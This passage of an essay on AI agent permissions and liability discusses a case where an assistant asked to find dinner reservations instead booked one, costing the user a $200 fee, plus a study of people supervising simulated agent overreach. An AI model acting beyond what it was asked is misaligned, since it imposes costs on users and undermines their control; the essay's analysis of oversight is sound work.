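Narrow permissions work less well for actions that an assistant sometimes needs to take. Vogel gives the example of the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. An assistant that could never book tables would be safer but less useful. One that may book them has to recognise when "find" doesn't mean "book", which is the same kind of problem as the printer's email.

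People also struggle to set the limits themselves. Salerno and colleagues describe Yan's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Developers may therefore need to set bounded permissions, at least for the most damaging actions, as with Claude Duet's ban on moving money between bank accounts.

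Such a ban is a small-scale withdrawal, since it removes one ability from everyone, including people who would have used it safely. The two positions are closer than they seem if developers decide on each ability separately. They could keep letting assistants read and draft, but withhold the ability to send messages to strangers until tests with real users show that people can catch the wrong ones in time.

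Who is liable when a permitted action goes wrong remains an open question. The AI Incident Database lists Yue as both a deployer of the agent and a person it harmed. Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming the algorithm for their own failures. According to Vogel, California law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It is less clear whether they can escape it by arguing that the owner clicked "allow".
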